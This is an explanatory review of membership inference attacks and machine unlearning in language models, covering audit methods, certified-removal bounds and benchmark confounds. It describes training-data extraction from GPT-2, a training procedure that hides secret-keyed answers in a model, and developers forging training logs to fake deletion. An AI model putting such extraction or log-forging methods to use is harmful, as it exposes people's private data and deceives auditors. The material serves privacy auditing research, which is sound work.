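# Can membership inference attacks certify that a language model has forgotten a text?

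## What membership inference measures and what unlearning promises

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given text was in its training data. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain texts. Researchers developed the two separately, membership inference to study privacy leaks and unlearning to honour deletion requests without retraining a model from scratch. A developer that has unlearned a news archive or a set of medical notes may now audit the altered model with a membership inference attack and offer the attack's failure as evidence that the model has forgotten the texts. Publishers and authors use successful attacks to argue that a company trained on their work.

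### Probability and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, usually divided by the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable:

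loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, and the loss is the average, 2.23. The third token, which is the least probable, accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of this average (here about 9.3), which ranks texts in the same order.

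Language models are trained by gradient descent, in which the training program computes the model's loss on a batch of texts and shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If these updates raise the third token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the loss on the example falls from 2.23 to 1.46. Much of what a model learns this way also lowers the loss on texts outside the training data, since grammar and common facts help with any English text. Membership inference depends on whatever additional drop in loss is specific to the training texts.

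That extra drop can be small on average and large for particular texts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web text. The model's loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on held-out text. Yet among 1,800 generated samples they inspected, the researchers found 604 distinct pieces of memorised training text, some of which appeared in only one training document.

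### A threshold on ten texts

Membership tests were used on pooled data, in genomics for example, before they were used on machine-learning models. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied them to classifiers, which are models that sort records into categories. The worry was that if a hospital trains a model on patients with some disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. The attack used extra models, trained on data the attacker controlled, to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. On models trained on retail purchases, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's.

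A year later, *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could do almost as well with far less work by looking only at the model's error on the record. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. To attack a language model, the attacker computes the model's loss on a text and flags the text as a member if the loss is below a threshold.

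Imagine an auditor with ten texts of equal length who happens to know which five the model trained on.

| Text | In the training data? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | yes | 1.8 |
| Recipe | yes | 2.1 |
| Software licence | no | 2.2 |
| Film review | yes | 2.4 |
| Travel blog | no | 2.7 |
| Court summary | yes | 2.9 |
| Obituary | no | 3.0 |
| List of rare surnames | yes | 3.3 |
| Chemistry abstract | no | 3.4 |
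| Poem | no | 3.6 |

With the threshold at 2.5, the attack flags the match report, the recipe, the software licence and the film review. Three of these are among the five members, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 60%. The other is one of the five non-members, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. A stricter threshold of 2.15 lowers the TPR to 40% and the FPR to zero, while a looser one of 3.1 raises them to 80% and 60%.

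Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member. The five members and five non-members in the table form 25 pairs. The match report and the recipe each have a lower loss than all five non-members, the film review than four, the court summary than three and the surname list than two. The member therefore has the lower loss in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

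Attacks on real language models separate members from non-members much less cleanly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew members and non-members from the same sources. On Wikipedia text, the loss attack reached an AUC of 0.516 against a 12-billion-parameter model. Except on computer code, no attack exceeded 0.6 on any of the models.

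Part of the trouble is that loss depends on the difficulty of the text as well as on training. In the toy table, the software licence has a low loss because it consists of stock phrases that any model predicts well, and the surname list has a high loss because rare names stay hard to predict even after training. The zlib-normalised score corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common file compressor. If the licence shrinks to 100 bytes and the film review to 200, their ratios are 0.022 and 0.012, and the review now correctly ranks as the likelier member. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues inspected 100 samples from each ranking that began with snippets of web text. They confirmed that 67 from the zlib ranking were memorised, against 39 from the perplexity ranking.

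*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Min-K% score, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, the lowest 20% in the paper's experiments. The hypothesis is that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. In the three-token example, the score would use only the token with probability 0.01. Researchers still use a descendant of this score as a baseline, as in *Gap-K%* (2026). Other attacks compare the model under test with reference models, which the auditor trains or obtains to learn how scores look when a model has or hasn't trained on a text.

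Yeom and colleagues also related the success of such attacks to overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. They measured success as the TPR minus the FPR, which in the toy example is 0.4 at the threshold of 2.5. For a simple attack that answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss, this difference equals the gap between average loss on new and on training data, divided by the largest possible loss. Overfitting is therefore enough to expose members, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure that hides answers to secret queries in the model, so an attacker with the keys can identify members almost perfectly even though the model hardly overfits. A developer therefore cannot rule out leakage by showing that the gap between training and test loss is small.

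### Exact and inexact unlearning

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, the texts to be unlearned, and a retain set, the texts to be kept. Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as a procedure that produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Matching a retrained model on a list of test prompts does not meet this definition.

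The obvious way to unlearn a text is to delete the forget set from the training data and retrain the model. This is reasonable for a small classifier but prohibitively expensive for a large language model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on the final training runs of its released models, such as GPT-4.5, at about $500 million. It has also projected from the trend in costs that the largest single runs will pass a billion dollars by 2027. Deletion requests keep arriving, one at a time. A developer could save them up for the next model, but the old one would stay in use until then.

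In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less compute than full retraining. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their answers. To delete a text, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. Hayes and colleagues doubt that this suits today's large models, because each shard must hold enough data to train a good model, running many models at once takes a lot of compute, and if the forget set is spread over most of the shards, the compute needed to delete it approaches that of full retraining.

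Most work on language models therefore uses inexact unlearning, which adjusts the existing model without guaranteeing that it has forgotten the text. The basic method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for specific token sequences. On models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, a few updates protected the chosen sequences from extraction with little harm to general ability, but forgetting many sequences at once did substantial damage.

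Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced such damage to the method itself. The loss has no upper limit, and gradient ascent goes on pushing just as hard at a text the model already finds wildly improbable. In their tests the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, eases off as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. NPO minimises

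(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive setting. The effect is to multiply each text's gradient-ascent step by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1 that weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than before. As β approaches zero the weighting disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when asked to forget half the training data; earlier methods struggled with a tenth. The method does not remove the need for a check, because nothing in the formula refers to the retrained model. NPO makes the forget set less probable, and how improbable the retrained model would find those texts is a separate matter.

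### Why researchers joined the two

People want unlearning to take less compute than retraining, leave the model performing well, and produce a model that resembles one retrained without the text. The first two are easy to measure. Comparing weights is little help with the third because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. Researchers therefore have to compare behaviour, and membership inference was already available as a test. If a model has forgotten a text, an attacker should no longer be able to tell that the developer used it.

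Hayes and colleagues set this up as a game in which an attacker receives a text and a model and must decide whether the model unlearned the text or never trained on it. If unlearning and retraining yield the same distribution of models, even the best possible attacker can only guess. Ordinary membership inference tests only whether the model trained on the text, and gradient ascent can pass that test but fail the game. Suppose it raises the loss on the match report from 1.8 to 9, while a retrained model would have given 2.6. The threshold attack then classes the report as a non-member, and the audit records a success. But an attacker looking for signs of unlearning would easily detect it, because the loss is far higher than a retrained model's.

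A failed attack also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the text. Every attack fails if the model has forgotten the text perfectly, but an auditor runs only one attack or a handful, and a weak attack fails whether or not the model has forgotten anything. Hayes and colleagues argue that weak attacks had given the field a false sense of privacy. Jang and colleagues chose not to use membership inference and instead counted a sequence as forgotten when the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text.

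An early audit by Shi and colleagues shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of score. Eldan and Russinovich had altered a Llama 2 chat model to make it forget the Harry Potter novels. Shi and colleagues cut the first four books into about 1,000 passages and looked for those whose Min-K% score was nearly the same in the original and altered models. They found 188. Using perplexity alone, they found none. They then gave the altered model the first 200 words of each of the 188 passages and sampled continuations. For ten passages, GPT-4 rated the result at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the book.

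The altered model could also still answer that Hedwig is a white owl. That is weaker evidence than the continuations, because a model could learn this from an encyclopedia entry or a fan site without training on the novels. Both failed and successful attacks can thus be read in more than one way. An attack may fail because the text left no trace or because the attack was too weak to find it. If it succeeds, the developer may have trained on that very text, but the score may instead reflect something else the model learned.

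## Stating the claim: four meanings of "forgotten"

Suppose a local newspaper reports a burglary and prints the victim's name, Ruth Palmer, and her address, 14 Mill Lane. A developer trains a language model on the article. Palmer asks for its deletion, and the developer runs an unlearning method and tells her that the model has forgotten the article. That could mean any of four things:

- The model did not train on the article.
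- Nobody can tell the model apart from one retrained without the article.
- The model cannot reproduce the article.
- The model no longer has the knowledge in the article, including where Palmer lives.

One of these can be true while another is false. The unlearned model was trained on the article, and no later change to its weights can alter that. A retrained model might still give the address if the retain set includes a street directory. Gradient ascent can leave a model that is unable to reproduce the article but is easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

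A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption we keep until the evidence against it is strong enough. Whoever has to reject it bears the burden of proof. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. In Palmer's case, the null hypothesis depends on whether the developer is trying to certify the claim or Palmer is trying to refute it.

| Claim | Null hypothesis the developer must reject to certify it | Null hypothesis Palmer must reject to refute it |
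|---|---|---|
| The model did not train on the article | It did | It did not |
| Nobody can tell it from a retrained model | It differs from retrained models by more than a stated amount | It does not differ from them |
| It cannot reproduce the article | Some prompt makes it output the article | No prompt does |
| It no longer has the knowledge | Someone can get the address out of it | Nobody can |

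Palmer can refute the claim about reproduction with one prompt that makes the model print the article, and the claim about knowledge with one answer too specific to be a lucky guess. To prove them, the developer would have to rule out every prompt and, for the address, every other way of recovering it, such as a little further training.

Membership inference is relevant to whether the model trained on the article and whether it differs from a retrained model. An auditor who treats a failed attack as proof misplaces the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the model did not train on the article, fails to reject that assumption, and reports it as a finding. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) places the burden on whoever proposes the unlearning method. It defines an unlearning algorithm as an update to the model together with a certificate that the update worked, and requires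 more than empirical results for the certificate.

### The membership game for unlearning

The game that Hayes and colleagues set up to test unlearning pits an attacker against a challenger, who plays the developer.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some source of texts, trains a model on it, chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning method.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a text from the forget set, and on tails a text from the same source that was never in the training set. The attacker receives this text and the unlearned model.
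3. The attacker guesses how the coin fell, and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker knows the source of the texts, the training algorithm and the unlearning method, and can therefore train similar models for comparison. To test whether a model was ever trained on Palmer's article, the attacker trains one batch of models on data that includes the article and unlearns it from each, then trains another batch without it. The two batches' losses on the article show what loss to expect from a model that has unlearned it and from one that was never trained on it.

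An attacker who always says "heads" wins half the time, so researchers usually report the advantage, which is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of forgotten texts that the attacker identifies as forgotten, and the FPR is the share of unseen texts it mistakes for forgotten ones. With a fair coin, the attacker's accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, define the quality of an unlearning method as one minus the advantage of the best attacker. They average the advantage over every way of dividing the texts into retained, forgotten and unseen. On a single division, an attack that tends to flag long texts will seem to succeed even against a model retrained from scratch if the forget set happens to contain more of them. When the forgotten and unseen texts are swapped,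 the same bias counts against the attack, and the two effects cancel. Every attacker's average advantage against a retrained model is therefore exactly zero, which a single division does not guarantee.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Imagine that the attacker has rehearsed on a large number of models and sorted them by their loss on Palmer's article.

| Loss on the article | Unlearned models | Retrained models |
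|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 to 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Above 3 | 40% | 30% |

Flagging losses below 2 gives a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 10%, an advantage of 0.20. Flagging losses above 3 gives an advantage of only 0.10. Flagging both gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 40%, an advantage of 0.30. No other rule based on these ranges does better, because this one flags exactly the ranges that are more likely after unlearning than after retraining.

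The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can examine everything about a model. Let S be the set of models that the attacker would flag. The best possible advantage is

max over S of [P(unlearned model is in S) − P(retrained model is in S)]

which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is zero only if unlearning is exact. An actual attack uses one particular S, so apart from sampling error its advantage can fall short of the distance but cannot exceed it. Even the 0.30 in the example is a lower bound, since an attacker who looked at something besides the loss might do better.

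*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical example of the two-sided case, from a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some of the face photographs in its training data. For some unlearning methods, a single threshold could not separate the outputs of unlearned and retrained models, so the organisers also used attacks with two thresholds.

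A weak attack can miss much of what a stronger one detects. Hayes and colleagues tested two attacks on image classifiers treated with two of the best unlearning methods. A commonly used attack was right less than 60% of the time (an advantage below 0.2), while one tailored to each image was right more than 70% of the time on the same models (an advantage above 0.4). They also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on made-up private facts, such as a named person's salary, until it had memorised them, and then tried to make it unlearn them. The tailored attack's accuracy on these facts never fell below 80%.

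### The (ε, δ) guarantee

To certify that nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart, the developer needs an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, wrote down such a limit by adapting differential privacy, a standard from statistics that bounds how much any one person's record can affect a published result. An unlearning method meets it if, for every set S of possible models,

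P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When both are zero, unlearning is exact. Some newer certificates compare the unlearned model with the output of another procedure that uses only the retain set, instead of with ordinary retraining.

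Having weights close to those of a retrained model would not be a substitute. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.001, the model is very close to one retrained without the record, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was there.

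If S is the set of models that an attack flags, the definition becomes a limit on the attack:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If δ = 0 and the developer can prove that ε is at most 1, no attack can have a TPR above about 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, because e is about 2.718. Together with the swapped inequality, this also means that no attack can be more than 73% accurate in the coin-flip game, so a certificate with ε = 1 still permits a fair amount of leakage. With δ still at 0, once ε exceeds about 4.6, the formula no longer limits the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

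An auditor can also use the formula to find a lower bound on ε. If an attack achieves a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%, then e^ε must be at least 10, and ε at least about 2.3. This refutes a developer's claim that ε = 1. But ε could be higher than 2.3, because a better attack might reach a TPR of 40% at the same FPR, which would put ε at 3.7 or more. Trying more attacks can raise the lower bound, but it cannot establish the upper bound that a certificate needs.

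Even the lower bound requires many models, because the TPR and FPR must be estimated from them. If the auditor flags 10 of 100 unlearned models and 1 of 100 retrained ones, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so the data do not support any ε above zero.

### Procedures that come with an upper bound

Upper bounds come from proofs about how the developer trained and altered the model. Retraining has an ε of zero, as does retraining only the affected shard of a model built from shards. If the developer trained the original model with differential privacy, deletion requires no further work because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a model that never depended much on any one record already satisfies the definition. They add that most such models lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large. The guarantee also weakens for groups of texts. An ε of 0.1 for one article becomes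 5 for an archive of 50, which sets effectively no limit at an FPR of 1%.

Guo and colleagues' own method is for linear models. During training, the developer adds a random term to the loss. When a deletion request arrives, the developer takes a single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the weights close to those that retraining would have produced. A theorem bounds the remaining error, and the random term hides it. The errors add up over successive deletions.

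The proof requires a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, so that the developer can calculate how far the lowest point moves when a record is removed. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so it isn't convex. The Newton step also uses a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights.

A few recent unlearning methods do have proofs for neural networks. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested two of them on a small image classifier that was right about 55% of the time. Model clipping keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero, adds noise at every step and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Rewind-to-delete adds noise to the final weights, but its proof covers only training that processes the entire dataset at each step, and developers train language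 models on small batches. Nobody has shown that a large language model would still be useful after such methods.

In each trial, the auditor trained a model on the retain set plus a random half of some candidate images, unlearned that half, and then used the model to guess which images had been in the half. The more the guesses beat chance, the higher the lower bound on ε, which here covers deleting the whole half at once. The bound was about 80 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, similar for fine-tuning on the retain set alone, and 142.5 for a method based on curvature. The curvature method has a proof for convex losses, but the classifier's loss is not convex.

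The lower bound for model clipping stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the guaranteed ε to 100,000, which is too large to rule anything out. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, also had a lower bound of only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays. We therefore cannot tell from a low audit result whether a method has a meaningful guarantee, an empty one, or none at all.

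### The same weights from different data

The guarantee describes the models a procedure would produce if the developer ran it many times, but Palmer and her auditor usually have only one model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting that model's weights could not settle whether the developer deleted her article, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

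Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so two different batches with the same average gradient change the weights in the same way. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in the training log that contained Palmer's article with a batch that lacks it but has nearly the same average gradient. The edited log would show a model trained without the article, even though the developer had not changed the weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each real batch, they drew random substitutes and kept the one that best reproduced the training step. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step landed within about 0.000001 of the real one.

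They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, namely that it ran a particular algorithm on particular data and has evidence of doing so. This applies to certified methods too, because a proof about one algorithm doesn't help Palmer if the developer ran a different one.

Later work has made forging look harder. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, and a forger's errors must be small enough to pass for this noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that replacing whole batches at standard precision produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. The errors came closest to the noise when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and training used a low-precision number format. Even then, the results varied widely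 during training, and a forger must succeed at every step that used the example. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that substitute data will almost never work if it is drawn at random rather than engineered.

These replies make training logs more trustworthy, but they help only an auditor who has access to the log. They do not make it possible to verify deletion from the final weights alone. A developer unwilling to open its log might instead offer a cryptographic proof that it carried out the unlearning procedure, without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a framework for such proofs, with defences against forging.

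### What a failed attack is worth

Defenders of membership tests can accept all this and still argue that a failed attack is evidence. Scientists learn from a negative result when the test would probably have found the effect if it were there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that Palmer's article left a trace in the unlearned model, and runs an attack with an FPR of 1%. If the attack fails, that chance falls to about 9% if the attack detects such traces 90% of the time, but only to about 49% if it detects them 5% of the time.

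Triantafillou and colleagues based their competition score on this reasoning. For each forgotten photograph, they ran many attacks and kept the highest estimate of ε. But Hayes and colleagues found that the common, weaker attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order to the tailored one, so a developer choosing between two methods may be able to use the common attack, which takes less compute.

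The 90% in the example has to be the rate at which the attack detects traces that unlearning leaves behind. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object that auditors take conventional attacks, trained to separate training examples from unseen ones, and apply them to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. An attack that catches nine out of ten ordinary members by their low losses could miss Palmer's article every time if unlearning had raised its loss. To measure the attack's power in her case, the auditor would have to test it on models that had imperfectly unlearned similar articles.

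## Choosing comparison texts: date and source differences that imitate membership

A loss of 2.4 on Palmer's article means little unless the auditor knows the model's loss on similar articles it never trained on. Those articles should differ from hers only in that the model never trained on them. Suppose her article appeared in 2019 and the model's training data ends in 2022. The auditor cannot see the training data, so uses articles that the same newspaper printed in 2024 as non-members. The model cannot have trained on them, but its training data also lacks the new mayor's name and the shops that opened that spring, so it predicts these articles less well. Palmer's article would have a lower loss than most of them even if the developer had never used it.

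The gap between the two sets' average losses has two parts:

loss on non-members − loss on members = effect of training + difference that would exist without training

An attack measures only the total difference in scores between training texts and comparison texts. That total combines the effect of training, which the auditor wants to measure, with any difference the two groups would show anyway. The second part is zero on average if texts were chosen for training at random. If they were chosen by date or source, it can be positive or negative, and it can easily be larger than the effect of training.

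### Old pages against new pages

Developers of large models rarely disclose their training data, and few researchers can afford to train such a model just to test an attack. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found that most recent tests therefore used texts that researchers had sorted into members and non-members after the model's release. The members came from sources that developers commonly use, and the non-members were later texts from the same sources.

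The best-known set of this kind is WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues published with the Min-K% score. Its non-members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, and its members are 394 pages from before 2017. The design was attractive because a model released in 2022 cannot have trained on a page about an event in 2023, most developers train on Wikipedia, and a script can collect fresh non-members whenever new models appear. Across five models, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

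Those figures are hard to reconcile with the near-chance results that Duan and colleagues obtained on the Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, and the non-members came from its held-out test set, so members and non-members covered the same years. To test whether the matching dates explained the difference, Duan and colleagues kept the same models and the Pile's Wikipedia members, which date from before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.680. The AUC of the best attack, which also uses a reference model, rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

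The two sets of non-members differ in how much wording they share with the training data. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's own Wikipedia test articles also occur somewhere in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the later articles.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran a more decisive experiment. They first confirmed that Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 on the Pile's own split of Wikipedia. They then replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the held-out part of the Pile. The model had trained on neither set, so a membership test should have had an AUC of about 0.5, but the AUC was still 0.7. Min-K% was separating older pages from newer ones, and an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly accused the developer of using several hundred texts.

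### Classifiers that never query the model

A simple way to detect this problem is to use a blind classifier, which guesses membership from the text alone, without access to the model. If the texts had been split at random, it could do no better than an AUC of 0.5, so a higher AUC shows that the two sets differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built blind classifiers for eight published evaluation sets. Their simplest rule for WikiMIA labels a passage a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. At an FPR of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack had identified 43.2%. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, on 80% of the texts. It identified 94.7% of members in the rest.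 A third method looked for rare words or phrases that are much more common among members.

| Evaluation set | How the two sets differ by design | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017 / from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books / books from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
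| Research papers | All earlier months / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers | February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Uploaded before / after the model's release | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Several of these margins are tiny, and the comparison is not quite even. The bag-of-words classifier is trained on labelled members and non-members, while attacks such as Min-K% use no labels, so its higher scores do not prove that the attacks detect only dates. But the date rule also beat the best attack on WikiMIA, and it needs no labels. Das and colleagues conclude that scores on such sets are no evidence of how much a model reveals of its training data, since an attack could achieve them without extracting anything from the model.

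Meeus and colleagues independently trained a similar word-count classifier on six collections of texts and examined which words it used. On WikiMIA it had an AUC of 0.99, mostly from the years mentioned in the pages. On BookMIA it reached 0.94, and the words that distinguished the two sets of books were fragments of contractions such as "didn't", because the sets followed different formatting conventions. Paper abstracts rarely contain dates, but the classifier still reached 0.60 on them because words like "training" and "github" had become more common.

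The Project Gutenberg books show how hard it is to remove such differences one at a time. Some of the same researchers had earlier assembled this set, taking care to match members and non-members by publication year, between 1850 and 1910. The blind AUC was still close to 1, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard notices it adds at the start and end of each file. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.89. The books that volunteers uploaded later also contained less old-fashioned typography and fewer racial slurs.

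Taking both sets from close to the cutoff helps more. Meeus and colleagues borrowed this idea from economics, where researchers estimate the effect of a welfare programme by comparing families just above and just below the income limit. They compared research papers from February 2023, the last month in one model's training data, with papers from March. The blind AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.534, and attacks on the model did little better than chance. New topics can still appear within a month. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

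Rare features can also give some members away even when members and non-members look alike on average. LAION-MI is a set of images and captions whose non-members were filtered until a classifier could hardly tell the captions apart on average. Das and colleagues searched for rare giveaways and still identified 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, against 2.5% for the best membership inference attack. An accusation needs a low FPR, and a blind AUC near 0.5 is little evidence of how well a blind attack performs there.

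Researchers have kept publishing sets with the same fault. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA that moves the date boundary, and acknowledged that the update probably inherits the original's problem. *FiMMIA* (2025) ran blind classifiers on several recently proposed text and image benchmarks and found severe differences in most of them, judging only LAION-MI to be mostly unaffected.

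### Filters and edits that create new differences

Even in a random split, many "non-members" are partly members, because much of the held-out text also occurs in the training data, in quotations, boilerplate and copied code. Removing the held-out texts that overlap most with the training data makes the sets differ again, because only one side is filtered. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of the loss attack on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and that of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The remaining non-members were the most unusual texts in the set, and any model would have predicted them less well. Meeus and colleagues later showed that a blind classifier could separate sets filtered this way with an AUC of up to 0.86. Duan and colleagues had warned against using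 this filter to build benchmarks.

According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), even removing exact copies can make members and non-members differ if it is done after the split. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a collection. If both copies land in the training part, the compilers delete one, but if both land in the held-out part, they keep both, because they compare held-out texts only with the training part. Duplicates are then more common among non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids this problem.

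Wang and colleagues found a way to avoid the problem for models whose developers publish the training order and intermediate versions. They used the version of Pythia at training step 97,000, when it had nearly finished its first pass through the data. They counted texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 at any of the five model sizes. The standard error was about 0.013, so the tests could have missed a real effect of 0.01 or 0.02.

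An auditor might instead build a non-member by changing one word of the text under test, which keeps the date, author and subject the same. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this with sentences from six classic novels, using a public index to count how often each sentence occurs in the training data of the OLMo 2 models. In each of 92 pairs, a near-synonym replaced one word of the original, such as "cottage" for "house", and a search of the index found no copies of the new sentence. The original had the lower loss in more than 90% of pairs, typically by about 0.4 per token. If memory caused this gap, it should grow with the number of copies, but it was about the same for sentences that occurred once as for sentences that occurred a hundred times. The gap arose mostly because the novelist's word fit the sentence better than the substitute did.

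Nik Khah also kept twelve famous lines as members and changed only what he compared them with. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.83 against one-word edits and 0.94 against plain modern sentences written for the study. The confidence intervals overlap because there are so few lines, but Duan and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction on a much larger scale.

### A benchmark with matched texts

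*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to remove these differences. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for every stage of their training. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text, including web pages, computer code, mathematics problems and chat transcripts. Each kind has about 217,000 tokens of members and as many of non-members.

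The benchmark takes non-members from the same source as the training data, using either a held-out portion or texts that the developers did not use. The unused texts are often of lower quality, which is why the developers rejected them. From question-and-answer forums, for example, the developers kept only questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. The benchmark therefore takes non-members from just below the quality threshold and members from just above it.

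The next step is to check that the model did not train on the non-members. Shi, Xiang and colleagues look up every sequence of 13 tokens from each candidate text in an index of the full training data, and discard the candidate if 20% or more of its sequences occur there. The remaining texts have an average overlap of 5.3%. An earlier benchmark discarded only texts with an overlap above 80%.

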